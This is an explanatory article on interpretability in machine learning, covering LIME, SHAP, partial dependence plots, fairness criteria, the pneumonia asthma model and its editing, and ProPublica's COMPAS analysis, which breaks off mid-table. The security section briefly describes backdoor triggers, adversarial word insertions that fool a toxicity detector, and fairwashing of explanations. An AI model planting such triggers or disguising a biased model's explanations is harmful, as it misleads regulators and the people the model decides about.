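# Interpretability as a means to fairness, security and alignment with human understanding in machine learning

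## What interpretability is and what it is expected to achieve

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine learning model reaches its outputs. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets so that the function fits past examples. A lender's model might take in an applicant's income and debts and return the probability that the applicant will repay. A person can follow the whole calculation if the model has only a few parameters, but if it has millions, even engineers who can inspect every parameter may be unable to explain why an applicant was rejected.

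Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Many papers use the term "explainability" instead, sometimes for the same idea and sometimes only for methods that explain models too complicated to read. In either usage, an explanation is any account of a model's workings or of a single output that is given to a person, such as a plot or a written reason for a refusal.

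Companies and regulators want interpretability mostly because they hope it will let them check that a model is fair, that it is secure, and that it reasons in a way people would accept. Some treat it as a precondition. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, called interpretability and explainability a "sine qua non" in its guidance on managing AI risks (EDPS, 2025), in a chapter placed before its analysis of fairness and security. The opposing view is that fairness and security are properties of what a model does, so a behavioural test, which looks only at inputs and outputs, might show whether a model is fair and secure without anyone understanding how it works.

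### Models people can read, and explanations added afterwards

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for people to read directly. Examples are a short decision tree and a scorecard that adds and subtracts points. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, points out that having few non-zero parameters and few inputs helps, but that interpretability remains partly subjective, since two people can read the same model and disagree about whether they understand it.

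A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, usually to a model that people cannot interpret, and it may not match what the model does. Leblanc repeats the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. A post hoc explanation of a complicated model therefore always leaves something out, and a reader who cannot inspect the model has trouble telling what. Leblanc gives the example of two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, one with correct labels and the other with random labels. Heat maps of the "important" pixels looked similar for both, even though the second network had learned nothing about digits.

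Readable models also have limits, and they are not always available. Leblanc cites Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that have almost the same regression line but look quite different when plotted. A reader can see from the line exactly what the model computes, but not whether a line suits the data. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models where feasible, but note that nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model, so post hoc methods are often the only tools.

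Some of those methods examine a neural network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. If a concept such as gender appears to correspond to a line in the space of activations, researchers call that line a direction and can measure how far a given input's activations lie along it. Other methods vary the model's inputs without looking inside it.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as a lender's refusal of a particular applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's general pattern. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people looking for bias need global explanations, while people justifying a particular decision need local ones. Neither kind can replace the other, because an input that matters a great deal for one applicant may hardly matter overall.

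### LIME, SHAP and partial dependence plots

The commonest post hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gets its scores by fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case x:

explanation of x = the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

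Here f is the original model, Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and L measures how badly g approximates f close to x. L is usually the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over many altered copies z of x, where the weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from x. For a text classifier, the method makes many copies of the document, deletes random words from each, and runs the model on them. It then fits a linear formula that may use only a few words, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation.

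Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on posts it had not trained on. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task and fails elsewhere. The accuracy test did not reveal it because the test posts had the same headers. A test on writing from another source would probably have revealed it too, but only if someone had thought to run one.

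SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the n inputs and the payoff is the model's output. For input i the score is

φ(i) = sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of inputs in S and v(S) is the output one would expect knowing only those inputs. The fraction looks forbidding but has a simple meaning. Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time; the fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φ(i) is the average change in the expected output at the moment i is revealed.

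Take a loan model with two inputs, which returns a percentage chance of repayment:

| | No existing debt | Existing debt |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 90 | 70 |
| Low income | 50 | 10 |

Suppose a quarter of applicants fall in each cell. The average score is then 55, which is SHAP's base value. An applicant with a low income and a debt scores 10. If the income is revealed first, the expected score falls by 25, from 55 to 30 (the average of 50 and 10), and revealing the debt lowers it by another 20. If the debt is revealed first, the expected score falls by 15, from 55 to 40, and revealing the income lowers it by another 30. Averaging the two orders gives contributions of −27.5 for income and −17.5 for debt. These add up to −45, the difference between the applicant's score and the base value.

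The scores add up to the output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that only one set of additive scores has this property and two others: an absent input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when a change to the model makes that input contribute more. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three properties, but Lundberg and Lee found other weights with which LIME's regression returns the SHAP values. Exact computation is slow because each extra input doubles the number of sets S. Twenty inputs give about a million sets, so practical software approximates the values.

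A partial dependence plot is a global explanation. It shows the model's average output as one input varies while the others keep their recorded values:

PD(income = t) = average, over all applicants k, of f(t, debt of applicant k)

The loan model's average score is 30 when everyone's income is set to low and 80 when it is set to high, so the plot is a line from 30 to 80. The 30 matches the expected score in the earlier SHAP example once a low income was known. This is because SHAP software commonly assumes that inputs are independent, and for a single known input it then computes the same average as the plot. The line shows a gain of 50 points from a high income, although the gain is 60 for applicants with debts and 40 for those without. When inputs are correlated, the average also includes combinations that rarely occur in practice. This weakness matters a good deal in insurance pricing.

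### Fairness, security and human norms

"Fair" has at least three meanings in this literature, and an explanation bears differently on each.

Group fairness means that some statistic of a model's decisions is equal across groups. The statistic may be the selection rate, so that a lender approves the same share of women as of men, which is called demographic parity. It may be an error rate, so that among people who would have repaid, the lender refuses the same share in each group. Or it may be the meaning of a score, so that a score of 70 corresponds to the same repayment rate in every group, which is called calibration. If the groups repay at different rates, a lender generally cannot satisfy all of these at once. Measuring any of them requires outcomes and group labels, but no access to the model's internals. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020)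 reports such a finding from 2019, that leading detectors of toxic posts were 1.5 times as likely to mark a post offensive if its writer was Black.

Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment, so someone must decide which similarities count. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, and psychologists who study organisational justice include in it consistency, accuracy, the suppression of bias and the chance to have a mistake corrected. An explanation might expose a bias, but it cannot provide a way to appeal the decision.

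Security covers four problems: shortcuts, adversarial inputs, backdoors and leaks. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as message headers, will break when the headers change. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to get a wrong answer. Kiritchenko and colleagues describe how in 2018 adding a friendly word such as "love" to an abusive post was enough to fool Perspective, a widely known toxicity detector. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a loan model might approve any application with a certain misspelling in the address field. Ordinary testing would not find this backdoor, because ordinary applications do not contain the misspelling. In a leak, an outsider recovers private training data or a copy of the model. Explanations can make leaks worse, because each one reveals a little more information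 about the model or its data. Three of the organisations interviewed for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) raised this concern.

The remaining goal, agreement with human understanding and norms, is the hardest to define. It partly concerns knowledge, as when a doctor wants a diagnostic model to use the signs that medicine recognises. It also concerns norms, the standards people expect a decision to meet whether or not anyone has turned them into a measurable target. Bhatt and colleagues report a small example concerning knowledge, from a company that reads drivers' facial expressions from video. The company had trained one network to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks, and heat maps showed that the cheek detector was relying on the mouth. Cheeks usually rise when people smile, so the detector would often have been right, but the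 engineers still considered this a fault. Whether it was a fault depends on how often the detector would encounter raised cheeks without a smile, which the heat map does not show.

### The argument from incompleteness

Much later work relies on Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument for inspecting a model's reasoning as well as its outputs. People want more from a model than accuracy, such as safety and non-discrimination. They can train and test for such a requirement if they can state it fully as a measurable quantity, but often they cannot. For example, nobody can list every test a partly self-driving car should pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Training and testing then rely on an incomplete statement of the problem and can miss failures it leaves out. People who can see the model's reasoning have a chance of noticing those failures by comparing the reasoning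 with a standard they recognise but have not managed to write down.

Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and calculate with it, but they cannot quantify incompleteness, because nobody knows what the problem statement leaves out. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations where the problem statement is incomplete. A scientist wants knowledge, which has no agreed measure. A safety engineer cannot list all the ways a complex system may fail. A lender wants a "fair" classifier, but fairness is too abstract to encode in full, or the bias is one that nobody anticipated. A clinical system optimises cholesterol control but does not account for whether patients will keep to the treatment. In the fifth situation, two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, conflict, and people have to settle the trade-off case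 by case.

They concede that systems that sort mail by postal code need no explanations, because mistakes do little harm or because long experience has shown that the systems work. More important, they grant that researchers had already formalised some criteria of fairness and privacy, and that rigorous work on these had flourished without interpretability. They therefore don't claim that one must understand a model to measure its approval rates by sex, and their argument applies to whatever such measurements leave out.

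How much remains is open to dispute, and the boundary between what can be measured and what must be inspected shifts. Once LIME had turned up the word "Posting", anyone could test for it by deleting the word and counting how many predictions changed. The explanation was needed to suggest the test, but not to run it. Perhaps the most defensible reading of the argument is that inspection is a way of finding out what to measure.

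The last step also depends on conditions that Doshi-Velez and Kim do not establish. The explanation must be true to the model, and the reader must recognise the fault and have the power to act on it. Doctors recognised such a fault in a pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Leblanc writes that interpretability "yields clarity, not a guarantee". A person may fully understand how a model handles postcodes without knowing which postcodes carry information about race.

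### Seven claims about fairness

The argument is modest; the literature that followed has often been less so. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, collected 175 articles that connect explanations with fairness, extracted what each one claimed, and sorted the results into seven types. According to these claims, explanations

1. help achieve fairness, in some unspecified sense;
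2. let people report whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion;
3. let people find the sources of unfairness;
4. let people reduce unfairness;
5. inform human judgements of whether a model is fair;
6. make people perceive a model as fairer;
7. let people build their own ideas of fairness into a model.

Deck and colleagues separate observing unfairness, as in the claims about reporting and sources, from altering it. Success at one does not bring success at the other. A lender may learn from an attribution that income drives the gap between two groups but have no acceptable way to stop using income. Improving perceptions of fairness is a separate aim and can conflict with the others. In one experiment they cite, explanations that helped people understand a biased distribution lowered their opinion of the system's fairness, as good explanations of a biased system surely should.

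Their most useful criticism is that some articles take a low attribution score for a sensitive input, such as sex or race, as proof of demographic parity. The loan model shows why it isn't proof. Say the lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more, which means everyone except low-income applicants with debts. Suppose the model also receives each applicant's group, A or B, but does not use it. If 10% of group A and 50% of group B have both a low income and a debt, the lender approves 90% of A and 50% of B. Comparing approval rates reveals this gap, but SHAP, computed in the common way that assumes independent inputs, gives group membership an attribution of zero for every applicant. Income and debt are acting as proxies, inputs that carry information about a protected attribute. Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP, which allows for correlation, would generally give group membership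 a nonzero attribution, because learning that someone belongs to B changes the loan score one expects. Two calculations that are both called SHAP can therefore give different answers about whether the model "uses" the group.

A high score for a sensitive input does not prove unfairness either. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests in college admissions. If richer students can pay for coaching and retakes, the same test score may predict different things in different groups, and a model that accounts for group membership could be fairer. Removing the group attribute, as several of the proposed repairs do, might then make the model less fair. They also collect demonstrations that developers can manipulate post hoc explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair, which researchers call fairwashing. This is a problem for regulators who plan to rely on explanations prepared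 by the companies they regulate.

### Who uses explanations

Most of these hopes concern outsiders, such as regulators and the people a model makes decisions about. But in the earliest systematic study of how explanations are used in practice, Bhatt and colleagues found that the main users were the machine learning engineers who had built the models. The study drew on interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Engineers used explanations for debugging and as a sanity check before launch, and feature attribution was by far the most popular technique.

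The individual cases show the obstacles to wider use. One firm supplied banks with SHAP-style scores for credit models. Risk analysts reviewed the scores to check whether a model used the factors a person would use. Applicants never saw them, although the firm hoped they eventually would. An insurance company wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was too slow and kept returning the same extreme outliers for everyone. At a company that moderated user posts, engineers used attribution for security. They ranked the words in a post by importance, then altered the top ones to find the smallest change that would reverse the model's decision. The sample was small and came largely from members of one non-profit, the Partnership on AI, so it is better evidence of what such organizations were doing than of how common these practices were.

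*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In the older studies, staff improvised their interpretability work. Since 2023, more staff have described set requirements, some driven by regulation, along with internal audits and versions of SHAP and LIME adapted to a particular audience. A 2020 study found that data scientists trusted plots they did not fully understand and talked themselves into accepting suspicious model behaviour, and research from 2023 to 2025 has repeatedly found the same. Nearly all of this evidence is testimony. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments.

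Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Just over half had wanted to debug a model and 58.8% to increase trust in one, while 8.8% mentioned complying with regulations. The last figure seems low given the regulatory pressure Deng and colleagues describe, but a small group that includes researchers may contain few people with compliance duties. About three quarters said the explanations had helped at least moderately. Yet 44.1% did not know how to check whether an explanation was good, and 23.5% had either assumed it was faithful to the model or not checked. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) also named judging the quality of explanations as a key difficulty.

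A user feeling helped by an explanation is weak evidence that it helped. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) audits SHAP-type explanations for settings like fraud detection and credit. It warns that current scoring methods may favour explanations that encourage automation bias, the habit of following whatever the machine recommends, without improving decisions.

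## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could read and correct

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared machine learning methods for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models estimated each patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment costs less and is safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the inputs. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

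The project chose logistic regression anyway. Another method it was comparing produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals had usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients in general. If a hospital had sent these patients home because of their low risk scores, they would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

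The team inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma rule too. This is likely, but Caruana and colleagues do not demonstrate it, since nobody found the rule inside the networks. The team knew several ways to deal with the asthma problem, such as dropping the asthma input or retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had found. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had also picked up the asthma pattern, but as one negative weight that anyone could see and change.

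### Why accuracy tests missed the fault

Developers usually test a model by training it on some of the records and comparing its predictions with the outcomes of the patients in the rest. Here, those patients had been treated at the same hospitals. The asthma patients among them had also received intensive care and mostly survived, so a model that rated them low risk predicted their outcomes correctly. Checking the predictions for asthma patients separately would therefore not have revealed the problem.

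The difficulty is clearer with the kinds of care written out:

P(death | asthma) = sum, over each kind of care c, of P(c | asthma) × P(death | asthma, c)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of asthma patients went to intensive care, where 4% died, and 10% received ordinary hospital care, where 14% died. Then 5% died overall (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14), and an ideal model would predict 5%. But the admission decision depends on an asthma patient's risk of dying if sent home, which might be 20%. Few of the records would help estimate that risk, and none of the 46 inputs in the data Caruana and colleagues used described the patient's treatment. Testing the model on another ten thousand patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the 5% prediction.

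Caruana (2017) concluded from this, in slides for a talk, that a model trained on a million patients is not safe to use, even with an AUC of 0.95, until a human expert can understand and edit it.

### How to read an additive model

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old data sets, with 14,199 patients, to see whether a readable model had to be a less accurate one. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M:

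log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + sum, over a few chosen pairs, of f_ij(x_i, x_j)

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. They equal 0 when p is 50% and about −2.2 when p is 10%, and adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. β₀ is a baseline that every patient shares. Each curve f_i gives the contribution of one input, such as age, and each heat map f_ij gives the extra contribution of two inputs together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

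The training procedure fits the single curves first, then ranks all possible pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining error and keeps the best. For pneumonia it kept 10 of 1,035 pairs, for 56 terms in all. The curves are built from many small decision trees, so they can capture bends and jumps in the data. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 resamples of the patients and used the spread of the results as error bars.

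The GA2M reached an AUC of 0.858 on 4,352 patients it had not been trained on. Logistic regression reached 0.843, and two hard-to-read methods that combine many decision trees reached 0.846 and 0.849. These differences are small, but the neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model recovered most of their advantage.

To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and looks at the height of the curve there. Age contributes −0.27 up to about 50, roughly nothing at 70, +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. Leaving the pairs aside, an 86-year-old therefore has nearly twice the odds of dying of a 50-year-old whose record is otherwise the same. The curve also jumps at 67 and 86 and falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the fall comes from overfitting, since the data contain few patients over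 95, and they wonder whether the jump at 67 is related to retirement and changes in health insurance. They warn against interpreting the curves as causal, because a curve can change shape when someone adds or removes a correlated input and retrains the model.

Some curves reflect how the data was recorded more than they reflect the disease. The heart rate curve looks strange because 91% of patients have their heart rate recorded as 0. There are no values between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff entered 0 for anyone in the normal range.

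The model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, as in the 1990s. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not yet investigated this.

### Editing the asthma term

Take a 76-year-old with asthma who is breathing fast. All the values below are invented.

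| Term | As learned | Asthma term deleted | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Age 76 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Asthma | −0.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Breathing rate 36 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total log-odds | −2.1 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Probability of death | 11% | 18% | 25% |

If the hospital admits everyone whose predicted risk is above 15%, it would send this patient home using the original model and admit them using either edited model. The edit changes one number and leaves every other term unchanged. Since each term averages zero over the training patients, a doctor can delete one without changing the average log-odds.

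The records don't show which edit is right, because they contain so few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Deleting the term treats asthma as irrelevant to risk, which is probably still too optimistic. Redrawing it requires a doctor to supply a number from medical knowledge, and the +0.4 in the table has no better basis. After either edit, the chronic lung disease term would still lower the predicted risk for an asthma patient who also has that condition. Dropping the asthma input and retraining might be worse than editing, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from a correlated input in the data, such as wheezing.

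It was feasible to read all 56 terms of the pneumonia model. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs for each of 195,901 patients. That model had more than 4,000 terms. They explained its predictions for three individual patients by listing the terms that most raised each one's risk, and did not try to examine every term. Such lists may help a doctor understand a particular patient, but they are a poor way to look for another problem like the asthma one, because the asthma term lowered the predicted risk and so would not appear on them.

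Smaller models can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise maps in GA2Ms are often so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each map to a single smooth hill, and it came close to the accuracy of ordinary GA2Ms on six data sets. The experiments did not test whether people would read the simpler maps correctly.

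### GAM Changer and the doctor's judgement

In 2015, editing a term required writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a tool that displays each curve in a web browser. A doctor can select part of a curve and flatten it, delete it, join its ends with a straight line, or make it rise steadily with the smallest possible change. Side panels show how the edit changes accuracy and which groups of patients it affects. The tool also records each edit and the reason for it, and users can undo any edit.

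Wang and colleagues, whose team included physicians, used the tool on the pneumonia model. They deleted the effect of asthma and called this a conservative step that might need further adjustment. The model also predicted a fall in risk after age 100, which gave centenarians the same risk as people 30 years younger. People who live that long may be hardier, but the physicians were unwilling to deny them care on such thin evidence, so they set the risk equal to that of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000, this edit affected 28 people and made the model wrongly flag two of them as likely to die. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. The tool showed that the people affected were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

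Their other model used the records of 26,564 children to predict which of them would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down before they treated for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk. The physician kept a plateau at moderately high breathing rates, which a straight line would have removed, because many children with asthma or bronchiolitis breathe at those rates and do not have sepsis.

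Some of these edits reflect values as much as knowledge. For very low blood pressure, where many readings were probably measurement errors, the physician raised the predicted risk anyway, because missing a child with sepsis is worse than treating a healthy one. Wang and colleagues say they might edit a prostate cancer model in the opposite direction, since false alarms in that screening do more harm. A developer could in principle apply the same preference by training the model with a higher penalty for missed cases, but editing the curve let the physician apply it only where the readings were doubtful.

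People can disagree about such judgements. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists, all volunteers who already used additive models at work, to try the tool on a loan model that scored applicants with almost no debt worse than those with a little. Five of the seven thought the pattern made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of repaying. Two of those five still removed it, one of them to avoid penalising people for having no debt. Another would not change it without consulting a finance expert. All seven gave the tool the highest rating for enjoyment, but one worried that it let anyone add whatever relationship they liked. Wang and colleagues agree that their safeguards cannot prevent someone from introducing a harmful bias or deliberately manipulating the model.

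Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance there, but their paper has no results from patients, so it doesn't show whether the edits help them. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes a later test of editing in meteorology. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a common type of GA2M, that finds overshooting tops (domes of cloud that rise above the top of a thunderstorm) in satellite images. Very fine adjustments made it perform worse. The paper recommends keeping edits general, basing them on physical relationships where possible, and not using the validation data until after a first round of changes.

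That advice is sensible for clouds, where performance on new images is a fair measure of the model, but not for the asthma term. Correcting that term would make the model look slightly worse on the hospital's own records, so a doctor who accepted only edits that preserved accuracy might have restored the fault.

### Do people notice faults in models they can read?

The pneumonia team noticed the asthma rule. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online to test whether readers generally notice such problems. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's weights, for example $350,000 for each bathroom, and the others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments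 and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow its advice any more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, even though the two-input model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

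The experimenters also included apartments for which the model was badly wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the model's weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not.

| Experiment | Participants | Variation | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the error |
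|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment. The fourth experiment fits that explanation, and so does the third, in which participants looked at each apartment before seeing the model. If they are right, a hospital might do well to have doctors form their own opinion before seeing the model's prediction, and to flag unusual patients automatically.

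The participants were members of the public pricing apartments one at a time, which is very different from physicians reviewing a model before anyone uses it. The experimenters also found the model's weakness by reading it. They saw that it overvalued bathrooms and invented an apartment to exploit that, which they note would have been harder with a black box. Their results are therefore evidence against showing a model's workings to someone in the middle of a decision, but much weaker evidence against inspecting the model beforehand.

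In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how well data scientists notice problems when they inspect a model. They gave each of 11 data scientists at a technology company a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six received an additive model with its curves, and five received a different model with SHAP explanations. The researchers had built six problems into the exercise and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion about a problem as finding it. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six.

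One of the problems is much like the asthma case. Kaur and colleagues had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, to imitate filling in missing ages with the average. The model learned that 38-year-olds are much more likely to earn a high income, and the plot showed a spike at that age. Four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. Another could not think of a reason for it, but decided it made sense because the explanation showed it so clearly. Only one participant noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. Ten realised that a model from 1994 might not work today, but they could have realised this without the plots.

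Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. Some respondents saw explanations with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. They had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as everyone else. Only about a third of all respondents declined to rate the model ready for use, and more experienced people gave lower ratings. The additive model was easier to read than the SHAP output, and people who used it answered factual questions about the plots more accurately. Yet across both tools, only 1.9% could accurately say what the vertical axis of a single-input plot measured.

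Neither study tested doctors on medical models. Physicians know that asthma is dangerous, whereas few data scientists know what 38-year-olds earned in 1994. The physicians' prior knowledge probably made the asthma rule so easy to catch. Being able to read the plot was necessary, but the spike at 38 suggests that it was not enough.

### Could trials and tests do the same job?

Some philosophers argue against requiring interpretability, since people can pursue safety and fair treatment directly by testing what a model does. Medicine already largely works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer recurs, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a hospital should judge a model by whether its recommendations lead to good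 outcomes, and choosing a less accurate model because people can read it will cause some avoidable deaths.

These critics argue that the model was right about asthma, since asthma patients who receive the usual care do have a low risk of dying. In their view, the mistake was to use a prediction about treated patients to decide who needs treatment. Anyone who asked how the hospitals had treated the people in the records would have seen that this problem affects every patient, not only those with asthma. The critics add that a readable model may even make matters worse by encouraging doctors to think its curves show causes. They propose approving each model for particular decisions, after testing it on those decisions.

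The usual reply, which follows from the argument from incompleteness, is that people can only test for a fault they already suspect. Someone who suspects a problem with asthma, for example, can switch that entry from "no" to "yes" in every record and count how many of a neural network's risk scores fall.

The critics could correctly answer that a computer can try all 46 inputs without suspecting any of them, which narrows the disagreement considerably. This would produce partial dependence plots, a form of post hoc explanation, and someone with medical knowledge would still have to review them and object to the one for asthma. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve a clinician's working understanding of a black box. An approximation would probably have been enough for a fault this simple. The additive model's advantage is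 that its terms are the whole model, whereas an average over a neural network's predictions could hide, for example, a reduction in risk that applies only to elderly asthma patients.

Recording the treatments would help less than it seems. A model given data on who went to intensive care could learn how dangerous asthma is without that care, but only if enough asthma patients had not received it. Those patients were presumably the mildest cases, so their good outcomes would understate the danger. A randomised trial avoids this problem and would be the best evidence that an admission policy works. But a trial of the uncorrected model would have found the fault by sending asthma patients home, and if there were few of them, the average result might still have looked fine. The 1990s team wanted to run a clinical trial, but excluded the neural networks because they were unwilling to expose patients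 to whatever else the networks had learned. Reading a model was a step before the trial and did not remove the need for one.

Grote suggests in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters only when it gets in the way of particular purposes, mainly ensuring that a model generalises and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. The asthma case is good evidence that opacity matters for generalisation. The model had to generalise from treated patients to untreated ones, the available tests could not show that it would fail, and people discovered the problem by reading a rule. The case offers little evidence about joint decisions, where the results of the apartment experiments are discouraging. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, also stops short of requiring explanations from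 every medical system, though it finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own.

The critics are right that deleting the asthma term did not make the model predict what happens to people who stay at home, and nobody has shown from patient outcomes that the edited version is safe for that purpose. They also have some support on a smaller point, because the warning came from a separate rule-learning system and not from the model people most wanted to use. A hospital could train a readable model just to find problems in its records. Even then, doctors would catch only the patterns that look wrong to them. Asthma stood out because intensive care had pushed the risk below average. If treatment had lowered a very high risk to an ordinary one, the curve would have been flat, and no doctor would have had a reason to question it.

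## Recidivism scores: whether a model uses race and whether its results are fair

The physicians who read the pneumonia model agreed that its asthma term was wrong, but there is no such agreement about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. It scores defendants from 1 to 10. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS and now operates as equivant, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

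In 2016 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica investigated how courts used these scores. Its report, *Machine Bias*, describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecution and defence had agreed to a plea deal of a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in prison. One of the score's creators later testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said that this would probably have been the sentence without COMPAS.

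Northpointe's questionnaire has 137 items, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The items include whether a parent ever went to jail and how many friends use illegal drugs, but not race. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the items assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The company kept the calculation of the score secret.

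### ProPublica's test and the company's reply

ProPublica could test the results without knowing the formula. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to later arrests and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

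| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share with a medium or high score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share with a low score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share arrested again (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

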